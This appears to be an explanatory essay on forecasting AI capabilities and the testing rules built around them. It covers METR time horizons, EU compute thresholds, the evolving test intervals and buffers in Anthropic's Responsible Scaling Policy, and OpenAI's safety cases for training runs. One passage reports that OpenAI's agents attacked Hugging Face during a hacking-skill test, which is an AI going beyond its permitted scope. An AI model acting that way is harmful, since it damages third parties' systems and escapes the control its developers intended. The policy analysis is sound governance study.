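By then the suite was running out of tasks that the best models failed. It had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. With so few failures, estimates of the task length at which a model succeeds half the time depend heavily on small choices in the fitting method. That March, correcting one mistake in the method lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones (METR, 2026). Since May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable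 with that suite.

### A trend in the level, and the next ability

Extrapolation works best on broad averages. In early 2026 one forecaster predicted that the best score on Epoch AI's combined index would reach 169 by the end of the year. The forecaster added roughly a year's growth at the existing rate to the leading score of 154. By July the best score was about 161, almost exactly on that path.

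Forecasters can't tell from the index or the time horizon which ability will come next. GPT-5 has a time horizon of a little over two hours. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even an exact forecast of the horizon would not have shown which tasks fell into each group.

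Time horizons differ much more between fields. According to METR (2026), horizons for mathematics are close to those for software, but horizons for tasks that require using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. The same post puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a similar split in METR's November results. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

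In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google use their own models to argue that the trend misleads even about software work. The models succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusts for unclear requests, and about nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times professionals who are new to each task, and an expert in that code could be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold correction leaves the benchmark horizons three to four times longer, and METR found that models do worse on messier tasks. A forecaster can therefore predict benchmark results correctly and still greatly overestimate what models will do at work.

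### Where the surprises came from

Most of the misses in this record come more from the forecasters and their measurements than from models breaking a well-established trend. The virologists' test is the clearest example, because models already had the skill and nobody had measured it. The MATH score did jump, but contestants had only one year's figure and little reason to be so confident.

Epoch AI and two partners analysed a survey of predictions for 2025 and found that the median forecasts were close to the results on most benchmarks. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the median was about 20 points too low, partly because respondents hadn't extrapolated the existing scores. Extrapolating would not have prevented every error, since respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025 and the best score was 81%.

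Other forecasters extrapolated from a trend that was about to steepen. Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog on AI forecasting, scored its author's own predictions from mid-January. By early March, the forecast for the software time horizon at the end of the year already looked clearly too low. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded even the trend implied by AISI's shortened doubling time for hacking, and they are the best candidates among these cases for a surprise that came from the models themselves.

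*AI 2027* predicted in April 2025 that training a company's next model to write code and browse the web would also make it a good hacker, and that this would happen in late 2025. A self-assessment in early 2026 judged models very strong at helping human hackers but left open how good they were alone. Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack in April 2026. The scenario was right about the ability and its cause, but its date was a few months too early.

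## Testing rules built on the expectation of surprise

Forecasters who misjudged dates and scores often anticipated the right ability. Governments and developers therefore need rules that don't rely on predicting when an ability will appear, and they have written several since 2023. Some of these rules would make sense even if every ability grew smoothly, while the case for others depends on how steeply abilities rise and how far ahead they can be predicted.

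Official statements have mostly made the modest claim that AI capabilities are hard to predict. In November 2023, at the first international summit on AI safety, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration with the European Union. It attributes the risks of the most advanced models partly to the fact that their capabilities are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict. It doesn't claim that abilities appear suddenly, so the Stanford paper about metrics, published half a year earlier, doesn't contradict it.

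In the International AI Safety Report of 2026, Bengio and colleagues likewise write that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. They stress that pre-release test results are a poor guide to how useful or risky a model will be in practice. They also describe a dilemma for policymakers, because evidence about risks arrives slowly while models change fast. Acting early may produce useless rules, and waiting may leave people unprotected.

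### Compute thresholds

A regulator who can't predict which models will be dangerous still has to decide which developers must test for dangerous capabilities. Training compute is a convenient criterion because developers budget for it in advance, so they know roughly how much they will use before there is a finished model to test.

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train counts as posing systemic risk, unless its developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that it will. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists the main duties that follow: to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, and report serious incidents.

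The reasoning resembles that of Anderljung and colleagues, who had argued in 2023 that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly. They defined frontier models as those that could have dangerous capabilities, because many of the precautions they proposed have to start before anyone knows whether a model has such capabilities. They suggested initially identifying these models by the very large amount of compute used to train them, and expected regulators to refine this criterion.

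A compute threshold can work without abrupt jumps in ability as long as compute is a rough guide to ability, and it works best if abilities rise smoothly with compute. If dangerous abilities appeared at scattered and unpredictable scales, any single threshold would be wrong for most of them. Sara Hooker, who had contributed to Anderljung and colleagues' report, made a version of this objection in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that people who rely on thresholds overestimate how well they can predict which abilities emerge at which scale.

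A fixed compute threshold also becomes less selective over time. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, it rises from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations in about 17 months, and a threshold that once covered only the leading models soon covers many that trail them. The threshold misses a model that gets much of its ability from longer reasoning. These errors are tolerable mainly because crossing the threshold triggers tests and paperwork, not a ban.

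OpenAI instead asks Congress for mandatory national regulation that is "capability-based" (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Such rules would fit the danger better, but regulators can't know a model's capabilities until it is tested, so they would still need another way to decide whose models to test.

### Test intervals and safety margins

Developers can also test a model during training. Anthropic (2023) committed to this in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which assigned models to safety levels and required stronger security and safeguards at each higher level. If a model approached the next level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training.

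Meaningful tests are slow and usually require fine-tuning, so a model can pass a dangerous level between one round and the next. To prevent this overshoot, Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and it aimed to design tests that triggered at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra compute, and Anthropic proposed to track it by measures such as loss. It also planned to test every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools.

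In the worst case, a model is just short of the trigger when it is tested. The next test comes at four times that effective compute, which is past the trigger but still below six times. That leaves the developer a further 1.5-fold increase in effective compute in which to stop. If a company trained a model with ten times its predecessor's compute and unchanged methods, it would have to test about two-fifths of the way through the run and again at the end.

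How well this works depends on the shape of the curve and on what the testers measure. Suppose the danger is a 32-step network attack, like the simulated one AISI built. Suppose also that each fourfold increase in effective compute halves a model's error rate per step, that the steps are equally hard, that success on one doesn't affect the others, and that the model can't retry. The table shows four rounds of testing for one imaginary model.

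| Round | Error per step | Average steps before first failure | Chance of completing the attack | Chance of at least one success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.0 | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 10% | 8.7 | 3% | 29% |
| 3 | 5% | 15.3 | 19% | 88% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 21.7 | 44% | Over 99% |

Suppose the developer wants its safeguards ready before the model completes the attack 40% of the time. If it counts complete attacks in ten attempts, it will probably see none in round 2 and one or two in round 3, then find in round 4 that the model has passed the limit, which gives it one round of warning. If it tested half as often, in rounds 2 and 4 only, it would probably get no warning. If it counts completed steps instead, the average more than doubles between rounds 1 and 2, which gives it two rounds of warning.

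The sixfold buffer is harder to set than the interval, because the developer can't turn "six times less compute" into a test score without knowing how fast the ability improves with compute. On these assumptions, a model with a sixth of the round 4 model's effective compute makes errors on 6.1% of steps and completes the attack 13% of the time. The alarm would have to be set at that success rate, though ten attempts would produce no complete attack about a quarter of the time. If the error rate instead halved with every doubling of compute, the alarm would have to be set at a success rate of 0.6%, or about one success in 180 attempts.

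So a rule meant to protect against unforeseen abilities still depends on forecasting them. For abilities that small models appear to lack, the methods researchers have tested since then can forecast less than sixfold ahead in compute. A single good post-training technique could also use up the whole buffer.

### What Anthropic kept and dropped

Anthropic ran into this problem within a year. In October 2024 it reviewed its own compliance and found that one round of tests had finished three days late, that some tests lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, and that the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic (2026) explains in its record of the policy's versions that it couldn't confidently predict the buffer with its techniques. It judged the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving "more smoothly with scale", and added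 that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

The new version dropped the buffer but kept the fourfold interval. The next major version dropped the interval too, as the changelog and text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) show.

| | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 2.0, October 2024 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective compute that triggers tests | 4 times | 4 times | None specified |
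| Timetable | Tests every 3 months | Tests after 6 months of accumulated post-training gains | A public Risk Report every 3 to 6 months |
| Safety buffer | 6 times | Informal estimates of the effect of further scaling | None specified |
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training | Do not train or deploy | Delay only in certain competitive situations |

The Risk Reports describe what Anthropic's models can do, which safeguards are in place and why the company thinks the remaining risk is justified. They also cover models that only its own staff use, if those pose significant extra risk. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, still includes the reports. But because they follow a calendar rather than compute intervals, a developer can train a model with many times its predecessor's compute between two reports, and version 3.0 doesn't specify a point during that run at which the developer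 has to stop and check the model's capabilities.

Dropping the pause commitment caused more argument. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also think Anthropic was unlikely to have paused anyway, and that the old policy let it lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. Anthropic's reasons were that pausing alone would let less careful developers take the lead, and that a company has a motive not to declare that it has reached a threshold if doing so triggers a pause. The second reason applies to any rule under which a test result has serious consequences for the company and the company interprets the result itself.

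Schuett and colleagues distinguish specific rules, such as a fixed test protocol, from broad principles, such as a duty to show that a model is safe. Specific rules are easier to enforce but quickly become outdated, so they recommend starting mostly with principles while the risks are poorly understood. Anthropic has moved in that direction, from fixed multiples to what it calls a strong argument. However, the approach Schuett and colleagues recommend depends on regulators and third parties closely overseeing developers, and Williams and Freund point out that the new reports still rely largely on Anthropic's own account.

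They also note that version 3.0 removed the references to cyber operations, which earlier versions had listed as a capability under assessment. Six weeks after version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company had tested the model's hacking skill anyway, but none of the four capability thresholds in its policy covered hacking.

### Before release and after it

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies typically plan to test models during training, before deployment and after deployment. When to test depends on what could go wrong. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, while a model with Critical capability needs them during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. That is why OpenAI paused some work on Astra in August 2026, weeks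 before the public could use it.

Imperfect forecasts are enough to justify testing before release. Even if every capability curve were smooth, a developer would want to check that its new model performed as predicted, because a change in data or post-training can shift the result.

Tests after release would be useful even if forecasts from scale were perfect, because people find new ways to use a model whose parameters haven't changed. For example, the prompt "Let's think step by step" arrived two years after GPT-3. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, if a released model turned out to have a dangerous ability it hadn't shown in earlier tests, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and review existing uses. Anderljung and colleagues likewise wanted developers to repeat their risk assessments whenever significant new information appeared.

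### Safety cases for training runs

Tests can cause harm. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of hacking skill, before any release, so a rule about what a company may release would not have prevented the attack.

OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally amounting to a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries.

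*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. The team running the training writes the case, and someone not involved in the training writes a dissenting report looking for weaknesses in it. The team must reply to that report. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of security, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody answers a high-priority alarm in time during training, the run stops automatically.

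These precautions don't depend on abilities appearing abruptly or on anyone forecasting when they will arrive. The training team has to assume the model might already have an ability nobody has tested for, so it restricts what the model can reach and watches what it does. OpenAI still uses the language of emergence, but to explain why it calls safety cases something to build towards. It says "emergent complexity" at each new level of capability makes them hard to do as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power. On this account, unpredictability is a reason both to demand a safety case and to trust it less.

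As The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out, the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to a model's use inside or outside the company. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before its public release. OpenAI wrote these rules for itself, and its managers hold the vetoes.

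### The dispute over speculative harm

Critics say that unpredictability was used to justify regulating harms that nobody had observed. They have a fair case about 2023, when the danger was still inferred from harmless abilities. The argument from unpredictability is also hard to refute, because its supporters can always reply that the testers used the wrong prompt. Anderljung and colleagues themselves warned against overregulation that would stifle innovation.

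A related complaint is that such rules cover the wrong models. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53. Williams and Freund write that company policies like Anthropic's served as a foundation for it.

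Supporters answer that uncertainty is itself a good reason to test, because testing reduces it. The strength of this argument depends on how much the precaution costs. Suppose a dangerous capability would cause $200 billion of damage, which is within Shevlane and colleagues' definition of an extreme risk. A set of tests that costs $1 million is worth running if it has more than a one in 200,000 chance of averting that damage. A delay that costs $1 billion needs a chance above one in 200. These figures are invented, and a critic can reply that any precaution looks cheap beside a large enough invented disaster. But whatever the size of the disaster, the delay needs a chance a thousand times higher than the tests do. People who disagree widely about the danger can therefore still agree on testing, but to agree on a long delay they would have to settle how likely the danger is.

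Events since 2023 have strengthened the case for testing, at least for hacking. Anthropic and OpenAI both found dangerous hacking skills when they tested models before release, and neither had published a forecast that those models would have them. Both companies tested under their own policies, so these cases are weaker evidence that a law was necessary. The history of Anthropic's policy is better evidence, because a company can rewrite its own commitments more easily than it can change a regulator's rules. In biology, the 2025 laboratory trial with beginners gives the critics more support.

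Most of these rules would still be justified even if every jump reported in 2022 had come from the way tasks were scored. Developers could safely test less often during training, because a smooth curve gives more warning between tests. The case would weaken most for the proposal that developers avoid large jumps in capability from one generation of models to the next, which Anderljung and colleagues listed among stricter future standards. That proposal would still have some use, because a developer who multiplies compute a hundredfold in one step can produce a large jump from a smooth curve.
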